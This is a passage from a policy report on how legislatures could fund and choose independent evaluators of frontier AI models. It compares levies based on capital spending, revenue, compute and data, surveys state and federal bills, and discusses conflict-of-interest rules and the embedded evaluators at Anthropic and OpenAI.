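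Connecticut has gone somewhat further in HB 5222, a broad bill that its legislature passed in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot programme in which the state can select up to five independent verification organisations to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards. Choosing the organisations and setting the standards gives Connecticut more influence over evaluation than a general licence would. However, selecting organisations for a pilot is different from ordering one of them to test a particular model. Kalkar and colleagues also mention no charge on developers to pay for the assessments in their summary.

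The pilot could still help legislators elsewhere set a later fee if the state records how long each assessment takes and what it costs. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797, enacted in April 2026, lets the state's technology commission study whether such organisations would be feasible and useful.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California and New York dropped this requirement. Michigan's HB 4668 contains a similar one, but CSIS judged in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to final approval.

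The Illinois law will probably bring independent evaluators more money than New York's assessment, at least at first. Every developer covered by the Illinois law will need an auditor, while New York has reserved none of its assessment for testing. The audits also address a weakness of SB 813 by giving evaluators some demand they can count on each year.

Each developer pays its own auditor, as it would under the FRONTIER Act, so the audits are not a levy. The audit requirement gives the state no money to repeat an audit, so officials who doubted an auditor's conclusions would need another source of funds.

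Neither Illinois nor New York has a public body that uses developers' payments to commission tests. Illinois could keep its annual audit but have developers pay into a public fund that hires the auditors. The state would then have to set prices, assign the work and handle complaints about both. New York already has a department that can collect the money, but the state does not require an annual audit.

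| Measure | Status | Who pays | What the money pays for | Does it meet the three-part test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, July 2024 version | Fee removed in August 2024; bill vetoed in September 2024 | Developers filing certificates, and possibly others | Running the Frontier Model Division and its board | No. Compulsory charge on a defined class, but no power to commission tests |
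| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Administering the Act | No. Compulsory charge on a defined class, but no express power to commission tests |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026; certification due by 2028 | No levy on developers; evaluators would owe any certification fee | Any fee would cover certification, not testing | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; auditors must register by 2029 | No levy on developers; auditors would owe any registration fee | Any fee would cover registration, not testing | No |
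| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Large frontier developers, under private contracts | Their own annual audits | No. Mandatory audit without a levy |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026; pilot programme | No charge on developers reported | No developer-funded testing reported | No. The state selects evaluators for the pilot, but without a reported levy |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | No charge on developers reported | Voluntary licensing; no developer-funded testing reported | No |

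## What the charges would be based on and how much they would raise

A legislature can write a levy in two ways. It can fix a rate, such as a percentage of spending, and let the total rise and fall with the industry. Or it can fix the total, usually an agency's budget, and divide that among the payers. Both need a charging base, the quantity that determines each company's payment, unless the payers simply split the bill equally. The main candidates give these formulas for one developer's yearly charge:

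- **Capital expenditure:** rate × spending on data centres, chips and other lasting assets
- **Revenue:** rate × sales
- **Computing power:** price per operation × operations used in training
- **Training data:** price × size of the model × amount of data
- **Agency budget in equal shares:** budget ÷ number of developers
- **Agency budget by revenue:** budget × the developer's revenue ÷ the revenue of all covered developers

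The amounts charged differ a good deal, even for the same company in the same year. Anthropic is the easiest example because it published its finances in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares.

### A share of capital expenditure

Koivula and Tlaie would ask each company for 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. They put the top companies' capital expenditure at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to the average amount that the large American companies in the S&P 500 pay for a financial audit. The comparison suggests that developers could afford the charge, but it is weaker evidence that the money would be enough, because auditing accounts and testing a model are different jobs.

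The estimate is probably too high, because the $19–100 billion appears to be the companies' entire capital expenditure, which also includes offices, warehouses and servers for ordinary web hosting. The rule as written covers only the part related to developing general-purpose AI.

Suppose a company spends $200 billion in a year, including $150 billion on AI data centres, and uses a third of that new capacity to develop models and the rest to serve customers. A 0.05% charge would be $100 million on its total spending, $75 million on the AI data centres or $25 million on the share used for development. The fund's rules would have to specify which spending counts. Only the company would have the records needed to divide its spending into these categories, and it would save money by classifying as much as possible as exempt.

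Revenue from a charge on construction would also rise and fall with the amount of building. A company that completed several data centres and then stopped building would pay much less the following year, although it might use the new capacity to train its most dangerous model yet. Averaging several years' spending would smooth the payments, but a fund that began during a construction boom would still have to plan for lower revenue afterwards.

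### Owners and renters of computing power

The larger problem with capital expenditure is that many developers rent their computers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If Amazon built a $10 billion data centre and rented it to Anthropic, the building and chips would count as Amazon's capital expenditure, while Anthropic's rent would ordinarily be an operating cost. Amazon would therefore contribute $5 million and Anthropic nothing, even if Anthropic used the whole site to train a new version of Claude.

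Amazon could object that it was acting as a landlord and that the rule covers only its own AI development. If the fund accepted this, nobody would pay for the site. If it didn't, Amazon could recover the $5 million through higher rent, and Anthropic would indirectly pay at least part of the charge. The charge is probably too small to change either company's plans, but the rule would still put the legal duty on a company that might know little about the model.

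If the charge covered rent as well as construction, it would also apply to the laboratories. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a 0.05% charge would raise about $4.5 million for those six months. This base would grow quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The same rate would raise about $400 million over the life of those contracts.

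The fund would then have to avoid charging for the same computers twice, once when the owner built the data centre and again when the developer rented it. Owners could deduct the capacity they rent to other contributors. That would solve the problem in principle, but the fund would have to reconcile the accounts of companies that supply, invest in and compete with one another.

### A share of revenue

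Revenue is easier to measure than AI-related capital expenditure, and it doesn't depend on who owns the computers. It also works better than profit as a basis for the charge. A charge on profit would have raised nothing from Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when the company took in $16.3 billion but reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss was mostly due to the company's rising value, which made the notes held by investors worth more, an increase that accounting rules record as a loss.

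No proposal described above applies Koivula and Tlaie's rate to revenue, but doing so makes the two bases easy to compare. The choice of period makes a surprisingly large difference:

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount over a year | Charge at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | $2.3 million |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $32.6 billion | $16.3 million |
| Second quarter of 2026, times four | $46.4 billion | $23.2 million |

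The 2026 figures are probably unaudited, as interim accounts in American prospectuses usually are. A cautious fund would wait for audited annual accounts, but in 2026 it would have collected $2.3 million from a company whose charge would have been about ten times that if based on its latest quarter. The fund could instead collect a provisional payment and adjust it once the accounts were audited, as tax authorities do with estimated tax.

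OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so it has no comparable prospectus. The same rate would yield $5 million for every $10 billion of its revenue, but outsiders would have to estimate that revenue from unaudited statements or press reports. A compulsory charge on revenue would require a legal duty to report it, with penalties for inaccurate reports. The thresholds in New York's law and the federal bills already make some reporting necessary, since officials cannot apply a $500 million revenue test to a private company without seeing its accounts.

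A charge on total revenue would be higher for companies with large businesses outside AI. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it would pay far more than Anthropic for testing a similar model. A charge on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but Google would have to decide how much of its income from an AI-assisted search page comes from AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude to their own customers, so the same sale could appear in both the reseller's revenue and Anthropic's.

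A revenue charge also bears little relation to danger. A laboratory that spent billions on a powerful model and used it only internally would owe nothing on it, nor would a company that gave its model away. The FRONTIER Act's revenue test has a similar weakness. A legislature could instead base the charge on either revenue or spending on rent and construction, whichever gives the higher amount. This would cover both laboratories with no customers and companies that had stopped building but still had revenue.

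### Dividing an agency's budget

With a fixed budget, officials decide how much testing to do before they send out the bills. The June discussion draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. This report uses that sum as a rough budget for a testing agency that fees might fund entirely.

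Five developers paying equal shares would owe $20 million each. For Anthropic, that is about 0.06% of twice its revenue for the first half of 2026, which is close to Koivula and Tlaie's rate applied to revenue. A small developer would pay a much larger share of its revenue, at 4% for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the June draft.

Charging by revenue would remove that difference. The developers and revenues in this example are invented, and their revenues add up to $100 billion:

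| Developer | Revenue | Equal share | Equal share as a percentage of revenue | Share by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $20 million | 0.04% | $50 million |
| B | $30 billion | $20 million | 0.07% | $30 million |
| C | $12 billion | $20 million | 0.17% | $12 million |
| D | $7 billion | $20 million | 0.29% | $7 million |
| E | $1 billion | $20 million | 2% | $1 million |

Under the revenue rule everyone pays 0.1%, which most people would probably consider fairer. But the agency would depend on developer A for half its money, and A is probably the hardest company to regulate. If A left the country or successfully challenged the charge in court, the other four would have to pay twice as much to maintain the agency's budget. With equal shares, they would have to pay only a quarter more.

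A mixed formula is a reasonable compromise. If developers paid half the budget in equal shares and half in proportion to revenue, A would pay $35 million and E $10.5 million. New York already splits the cost of supervising cryptocurrency businesses roughly this way. An AI version might need to exempt the smallest developers or lower their flat charge, since $10.5 million is still more than 1% of E's revenue.

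None of these splits accounts for how much testing each developer requires. E might release three new models in a year while A releases none. But charging for the actual work would give a developer a reason to resist additional tests. A fixed share avoids this because the developer owes the same amount however many tests the agency runs.

### Charges on computing power

Most frontier AI bills already use computing power as a threshold for which developers they cover. A legislature could also base each developer's charge on it. If the covered developers used a total of 10^27 operations in a year's training runs, funding a $100 million budget would require charging $10 million per 10^26 operations. A developer that used 4 × 10^26 operations would owe $40 million.

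A charge based on the computing power used in training would treat owned and rented computers alike, and cloud providers' usage records could help officials check the amount. Developers would also pay for models they never sold. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and a more efficient developer would pay less without its model being any safer. The law would have to state whether failed runs, experiments and later rounds of training count. If it counted only the final run, developers would have a reason to move work into earlier runs.

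ControlAI's American brief and Kalkar and colleagues would also charge companies further down the supply chain, but neither plan sets a rate for them.

Anthropic's accounts indicate how much a surcharge on customers could raise. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, and about 250 of them spend $10 million or more. A 0.05% surcharge would add $50 to an annual bill of $100,000 and $5,000 to one of $10 million. The 250 largest customers would together pay at least $1.25 million a year. A surcharge on every customer would raise as much as a 0.05% charge on Anthropic's revenue, but the government would have to collect it from thousands of businesses or ask Anthropic to do so.

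Customers also have no say in how Anthropic trains or tests Claude, so charging them fits poorly with the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay for testing it. The argument for charging a business is stronger when it puts a model to a risky use of its own. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that may need an evaluation when it is used to screen job applicants, even if it doesn't need one when it is used to draft emails.

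### The data tax of 2023

The most detailed formula comes from a proposal with a different purpose. In 2023, Sammet and Wale proposed a data tax, mainly to make training very large models too expensive while leaving smaller, specialised ones almost untouched. They wrote the plan for an Apart Research hackathon on policies to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, and published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk.

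A flat tax on data would not do this. Medical imaging and genomics use enormous datasets, and a count of the commonest English words on the internet would use even more, though none of these is a step towards general intelligence. Sammet and Wale therefore multiply the amount of data by the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. In its simplest form, for a model trained from scratch with no exemption, the formula is:

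**tax = c × parameters × bytes of training data**

Here *c* is a price that officials would set for each type of data and adjust as the technology changed. It would be lower for images than for text because image files are larger. Models below a size threshold would be exempt.

As an example, Sammet and Wale set a target tax of $1 billion for ChatGPT, which they describe as having 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. Dividing the target by the product of these two numbers gives a *c* of about 1.27 × 10^-16 dollars. At that rate, the tax on a model with 10 million parameters trained on 10 gigabytes would be about $13. The tax on ChatGPT would be about 200 times the cost of its training run.

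Each part of the formula responds to a way of avoiding the tax. A developer might train a model in small steps, each below the threshold, so the formula accounts for the data used in earlier training. Because the formula is linear, splitting a dataset into ten parts and paying for each costs the same as paying once. Sammet and Wale considered a steeper curve that would affect only the largest models, but they preferred a linear formula because researchers might discover how to build a dangerous model with half the expected parameters. In that case, a $1 trillion tax would fall to $500 billion under the linear formula, which is still prohibitive, but could fall to almost nothing under a steep curve.

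The definition of training data is a weak point because developers usually discard duplicates and poor-quality text before training. If a developer filtered 45 terabytes down to one, its $1 billion tax would fall to about $22 million, and the filtering might well improve the model. Sammet and Wale would check the amounts using chip usage logs, which companies would have to keep for at least a year. Those logs might show how much data passed through the system, but officials would still have to choose which figure to tax.

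Sammet and Wale compare their plan to a carbon tax, which makes polluters pay for the harm they cause to others. One commenter on the forum disputed the comparison, arguing that the harm from driving grows roughly in proportion to the number of drivers, whereas the first company to train a more powerful kind of model creates most of the new risk and companies that later build something similar add much less. The commenter suggested basing the charge on how a model compares with the most advanced one at the time. They also thought that fewer than five firms had a realistic chance of winning the race to general intelligence, so an international permit would be more direct than a tax.

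Another commenter doubted that anyone could enforce the tax, because a developer could train on servers in a country without it, or train several smaller models and combine them. Sammet and Wale asked for evidence that combining smaller models could produce a very capable system, since a model may need to be large during training to learn complicated things. A third commenter thought the tax might be easier to enforce than a carbon tax, because a few large data centres hold most of the necessary computers.

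The objection about the first mover also applies to a testing levy, but less strongly. A model more capable than any before it probably needs new tests, while evaluators can reuse existing tests on a model that only catches up. But evaluators still need to examine each model separately, because two models of similar ability can have very different safeguards. A testing levy could reasonably charge the later developer less, but charging it nothing would be a mistake.

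The purposes of the two charges conflict more seriously. A tax that stops large training runs collects almost no money from them, whereas a testing fund needs developers to keep paying. Sammet and Wale also planned to spend the proceeds on social programmes, safety research or help for poorer countries, and their plan includes no body to commission tests. A levy could use their formula with *c* cut to a fiftieth of its value, which would charge ChatGPT $20 million in their example, but a charge that small would do little to slow developers down.

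### What testing costs

Little evidence has been published on what testing costs, partly because METR does not charge for its risk assessments, so it is hard to judge what $10 million or $100 million in revenue would buy. The best-known figure is the roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits that METR used for its Hugging Face inquiry. According to Stan, METR worked with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

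At 0.05% of its doubled half-year revenue, Anthropic would owe $16.3 million, enough to cover about 40 token bills of $400,000. It would pay for far fewer complete inquiries, because the $400,000 leaves out the investigators' salaries. That figure is also presumably the price a customer would have paid for the credits, and OpenAI's own cost of supplying them may have been lower. If a fund bought the tokens at full price, part of the levy would go back to the developer as revenue. A fund would do better to negotiate a discount, or to count free tokens as part of a developer's contribution at an agreed value.

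Public budgets give a broader picture, although they also cover the institutes' research and guidance. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Anthropic's revenue averaged more than $10 million every two hours in the second quarter of 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI needed more resources and that testing experts were hard to recruit because they could easily earn more at private companies.

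*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a slightly higher starting figure of $11 million and presents the administration's request to raise CAISI's funding to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut total funding for the laboratory programmes of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI would gain, but the cuts elsewhere at NIST show that a testing centre funded by taxes has to compete for money every year.

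Britain spends considerably more. The science and technology department, DSIT (2025), allocated £66 million to UK AISI for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. It describes the later amounts as enough to maintain current operations and warns that all its figures are only a guide. With inflation at 2%, the last £60 million would buy about 6% less than the first, while developers' models will presumably keep advancing.

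If five developers shared these budgets equally, none of them would pay very much:

| Budget | Amount per year | Equal share for five developers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | $2 million |
| CAISI under the House Science Committee's bill | $20 million | $4 million |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 request | $28 million | $5.6 million |
| UK AISI, 2026/27 plan | £60 million | £12 million |
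| CAISI, June discussion draft | $100 million | $20 million |

Koivula and Tlaie's rule would raise $47.5 million from five companies if they all spent at the bottom of the 2025 range, and $250 million if they all spent at the top. The lower amount is more than four times CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026. The upper amount is about three times UK AISI's planned budget, at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. The rate is therefore high enough to pay for a serious testing programme, provided that companies do not classify most of their spending as outside the base.

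The $100 million figure is a rough estimate. Obernolte told the hearing that CAISI would eventually need about that much. He had earlier offered an amendment to authorise that amount in the Science Committee's bill, but he withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

Most of the money would probably go to staff. If each employee cost $300,000 a year, including office and administrative costs, $100 million would pay for about 330 people, with nothing left for computing. Fifty investigations with token bills as large as METR's would use $20 million of that, reducing the staff to about 265. That is still within the "hundreds" that Stein and colleagues thought a public testing body might need. At the same cost per employee, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 33 people.

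### Proposals that name no amount

Most of the proposals give no rate, total or fee. This is true of the plans from Stein and Dunlop, CAIP, ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Hassabis, and of the developers' fees in the June draft. New York's assessment and the registration fee in the FRONTIER Act will depend on what the responsible offices spend.

Leaving the amount out of the statute is defensible for a cost-recovery fee. An amount fixed in 2026 could be badly wrong by 2028, and a regulator can adjust a fee much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But when legislators vote for an open-ended fee, neither they nor the companies know whether each company will owe $2 million or $50 million. A statute could set a ceiling, such as 0.1% of revenue, and let the regulator set the fee below it.

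Of the proposals that give no figures, Kalkar and colleagues' comes closest to a full charging rule. Their evaluation fee would depend on the workload factors already described, the company's model families and the access that evaluators need. A sliding scale would reduce the fee for smaller firms. Their example is the International Accord, under which clothing brands pay for safety inspections and programmes in textile factories. Its fees follow a sliding scale and also depend on how many brands have signed.

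One way to turn this into a formula would be to assign points to each assessment. Suppose an entirely new model counted for ten points and an update for two. If the fund expected 50 points of work in a year at a total cost of $100 million, each point would cost $2 million. A developer with one new model and three updates would have 16 points and owe $32 million before any discount for size. A charge based on points would match the work better than one based on revenue, but developers would argue over every classification, since calling a new model an update would save $16 million.

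The fund would also have to set the price before it knew how much work it would have that year. If developers released twice as many models as expected, it would have to draw on its reserve or bill them again. Half as many releases as expected would leave it with unspent money, which is one reason Kalkar and colleagues want the law to specify in advance what happens to unused balances.

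## Who would choose the evaluator

Even when a levy funds testing, a developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. The proposals and laws described so far vary widely in how much control they give developers over that choice.

### From free choice to none

Illinois leaves the choice almost entirely to the developer. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the state's law requires annual auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies but doesn't name an authority to license them. A developer can approach several firms, ask how each would do the work, and hire the one it prefers.

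The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill of July 2026, would treat the yearly compliance audit in much the same way, but an IVO would need a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how its methods would keep up with the technology. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on licences.

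Officials would decide which IVOs were on the list, and the developer would choose from it. The bill's licensing rules don't require a developer to change IVOs after a set number of years, though the Under Secretary could probably add such a rule by regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation would eventually have the government assign one of a developer's two IVOs.

Under Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund, a non-profit would choose the evaluators. Developers would have no formal say in the choice, but an administrator that relied on voluntary contributions might hesitate to keep assigning strict evaluators.

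Kalkar and colleagues would go further by giving the choice to a committee whose funding developers could not withdraw. The remaining option is for one organisation to do all the testing with its own staff. Hassabis proposes a standards body that would do this, and Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes government examiners. Developers would then have no choice of evaluator, but if the organisation's methods were poor, every developer's test would have the same flaws.

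Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body that licenses evaluators should not also carry out evaluations, because the two roles conflict. By that rule, the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could not both certify auditors and test models, since it would then be setting the entry requirements for its own competitors.

### Awarding the work by committee

The procedure that Kalkar and colleagues propose resembles public procurement:

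1. The fund administrator issues a request for proposals. Developers, evaluators and suppliers of testing infrastructure may give technical advice on the request, but they have no vote on the award.
2. Each interested IVO bids by submitting a pre-evaluation plan. The plan states the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the proposed methods and the evidence needed.
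3. The committee checks each bid for technical adequacy, security, expertise and staffing, and rejects any that fall short.
4. It compares prices only among the remaining bids.
5. If several IVOs qualify, the committee rotates the work among them or holds a competition. It may not favour incumbents or decide on price alone.
6. The developer can object to the chosen IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications.

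An independent process would select the committee's members, who would serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw from decisions where they had one. When choosing an IVO for an assignment, the committee would also consider how the IVO's earlier work had fared in quality reviews.

A licence would cover only certain kinds of work. For example, an IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically test a company's cyber capabilities. If no single IVO had all the necessary skills, several could bid together, with one accountable for the result.

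The proposal allows either rotation or competition. Under rotation, an evaluator that knows its turn will come has little reason to give in to pressure, but it also has less incentive to improve. Competition rewards good work, but the IVOs with the longest records may keep winning. The committee could combine the two by rotating among all the IVOs whose recent work had passed review.

The limit on objections matters because a developer could otherwise keep rejecting evaluators until the committee offered a lenient one. The proposal doesn't specify who would rule on an objection. The obvious candidate is the arbitration authority that Kalkar and colleagues want for disputes between IVOs and companies.

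### One assessment under three rules

Suppose a developer needs an assessment of whether its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and two hypothetical evaluators, Alder and Birch, are available. Alder tends to give developers the benefit of the doubt. It would ask the model a standard set of questions, take three weeks and charge $1.5 million. Birch has written reports that delayed releases. It would have biologists try to get past the model's safeguards, take ten weeks and charge $4 million.

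**The developer hires any competent auditor.** If the Illinois rule applied to this assessment, the developer could hire Alder. The developer would save $2.5 million and seven weeks, with less risk of a delay, and Alder could expect to be hired again. Alder would lose work only if someone challenged its competence or a public failure ruined its reputation. Birch would need to find a developer that wanted a strict examiner.

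**The developer hires from a licensed list.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could refuse Alder a licence if its methods were inadequate. If an understaffed office licensed Alder anyway, the developer could still choose it, but Alder would now have more to lose. Alder would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment to check it. If a model Alder had approved turned out to carry an unacceptable risk, Alder would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

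Leniency would therefore win Alder this contract but put all its later ones at risk. The strength of that deterrent would depend on the chance of discovery. The exception might also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable problem, since a warning in the report would protect their licence. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to carry out the repeat assessment, so Alder could end up checking its own work.

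**A committee awards the work based on bids.** The committee would probably reject Alder's plan without considering its low price, because questions alone cannot show whether an amateur would succeed. Alder could add biologists and bid again at $3.5 million. If both plans were adequate, the committee might choose Alder because of its price or Birch because it was Birch's turn. The developer could object to Birch if its lead tester owned shares in a rival, but not because Birch was strict.

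Under this rule, Alder would gain nothing by pleasing the developer, but it might gain by doing less work than it had promised. Its fee would be fixed, so every test it skipped would add to its profit. Quality reviewers could find the work "materially deficient" and suspend Alder from new assignments, but they would examine only some assessments. A fund therefore needs inspectors who can recognise careless testing, even if it has removed evaluators' reason to please developers.

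### The case for letting developers choose

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written while Ball was a fellow at Fathom, makes the fullest argument for a market of verifiers. Under the proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies. Each would publish its own safety standards and audit the developers that had opted in once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models.

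Ball argues that competition would stop the rules from becoming more complicated and expensive, because a developer could leave a verifier whose demands became excessive. He also expects competition to encourage experiments. One verifier might generate its tests automatically, while another might use AI agents to monitor compliance. Some could specialise in open models, or in start-ups that build products on other companies' models. He thinks a single regulator would impose the same approach on all developers.

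Supporters of the FRONTIER Act, including Fathom, make a similar case. The bill would let each applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods, subject to minimum requirements, rather than require a standard government examination. Supporters can fairly say that no such examination exists. Kalkar and colleagues, who prefer a central fund, agree that some questions still lack reliable measurement methods.

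Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the technology in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company. They say that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A government that wrote a single compulsory test in 2026 would probably have to replace it soon.

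This is a good argument for having several verifiers, but a weaker one for letting developers choose among them. A committee could assign similar models to IVOs with different methods and compare the results, which would preserve most of the experimentation. Letting developers choose does put downward pressure on prices, and a developer can often judge technical skill better than an official can. But a developer that can leave a verifier over price can also leave because the verifier is strict, and will usually give cost as the reason.

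Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom". His commission could revoke the licence of a verifier that ignored violations, and a developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose its protection from lawsuits. These safeguards, like the revocation rules in the FRONTIER Act, depend on officials being able to detect bad verification. That Act's unfunded licensing office would probably struggle to do this in its first years.

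Unlike Ball's plan, the FRONTIER Act would protect the verifiers themselves from lawsuits. If a catastrophe followed an assessment, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection would remove one of the usual penalties for careless work, but it may be necessary. A small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a disaster that killed thousands of people, so without protection the market might contain only a few large firms.

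### Shopping around, and the shortage of evaluators

Who chooses the evaluator can affect a model's chance of passing. Suppose five licensed IVOs would fail a borderline model 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. If officials assigned one at random, the model would have a 70% chance of failing. A developer that knew the IVOs' records would choose the most lenient, reducing that chance to 50%.

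If the government licensed a sixth IVO that would fail the model only 30% of the time, the chance of failure would drop to about 63% under random assignment and to 30% under developer choice. More competition could therefore lower standards when developers choose their evaluator, unless the licensing office kept lenient applicants out.

Defenders of the market could reply that customers and insurers would put little value on a certificate from a verifier known to be lenient. That works only if outsiders can tell which verifiers are lenient. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report. But investors before 2008 could also read about the rating agencies' methods, and many relied on the top ratings anyway.

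The shortage of qualified people makes every selection rule harder to apply. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and heavily overlapping with the developers' own staff and contractors. For example, three people, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, recently investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

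A central fund would draw on the same people. If only three IVOs could assess biological risks, and one had a conflict while another was busy, the committee would have to pick the third, and rotation would achieve nothing. Licensing by category would make such shortages more common. The committee would also need members who understood the technology, and many of them would have worked with the bidders or hoped to.

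The fund could at least ease the shortage through its grants for training and new evaluators. Individual developers have less reason to train examiners who may later work for a rival. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock and colleagues, recommends that developers start hosting outside evaluators now. It acknowledges that this will take more capacity, which the field must build without sacrificing expertise or independence. Those aims conflict in the short run because the quickest source of expert evaluators is the developers' own staff.

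### Standards of independence

Most proposals also set rules about who may work on an evaluation, regardless of who selects the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between industry and auditing. They also want standard terms of engagement, to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. If every auditor had to insist on the same terms, a developer could not reward one for accepting a narrower assignment. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

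To enforce the standards, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Such a body would improve any of the selection rules, including the Illinois one, because someone other than the client would check the auditor's work.

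The paper's 48 authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. They include Ball and a representative of Fathom, which suggests that supporters of a verifier market take the problem of shopping seriously. They also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would have to follow the proposed rules.

Kalkar and colleagues are more specific about individual conflicts of interest. Evaluators could not assess a company if they or their immediate family owned shares in it. IVOs could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Otherwise, an IVO that had helped design a safeguard would be judging its own work. American law similarly bars financial auditors from providing certain other services to their clients.

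Rules about money do not address every source of bias. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington digital rights group, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva. Kalkar and colleagues report that the paper describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. The two groups share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, and the paper warns that this could produce an intellectual "monoculture".

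A committee might choose an evaluator who owns no stock in the developer and does no other business with it, but who still holds the developer's assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators state their value judgements explicitly and keep a record linking each finding to its evidence, so that others can challenge the findings. They admit that researchers do not yet know how to measure ideological conflicts. Recruiting from other fields, such as aviation safety or public health, would widen the range of views, but the recruits would need time to learn how AI models work.

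The FRONTIER Act leaves most of this to regulation. The Under Secretary would write the conflict-of-interest rules, require IVOs to report their sources of funding and make them audit their own staff and leaders for independence. The person who led each assessment would have to sign a statement that the IVO had no conflicts as the regulations define them. That statement would provide much stronger assurance if the regulations covered family shareholdings and recent jobs as well as direct ownership.

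### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since September 2026 two developers have been choosing evaluators to work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised on 12 September to bring in independent observers, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, twice what the June discussion draft would have authorised for CAISI.

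For now, Anthropic both chooses and funds its evaluator, Accenture. It said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so it may come to depend less on Anthropic. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. If many of those customers use Claude, it will have a commercial interest in the reputation of the model it is evaluating.

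METR joined on different terms. Six of its employees began working at Anthropic in October, with access close to that of the company's own risk-assessment staff. METR uses its own funding. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR has also separated the team from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team learns.

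METR's independence is still disputed despite these rules. Critics, including David Sacks, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Both can be right, since the critics are describing personal connections and METR is describing its funding. An outside body that selected the evaluators could weigh those connections against METR's expertise without having an interest in the result, though the connections would remain.

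Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chooses its own examiners.

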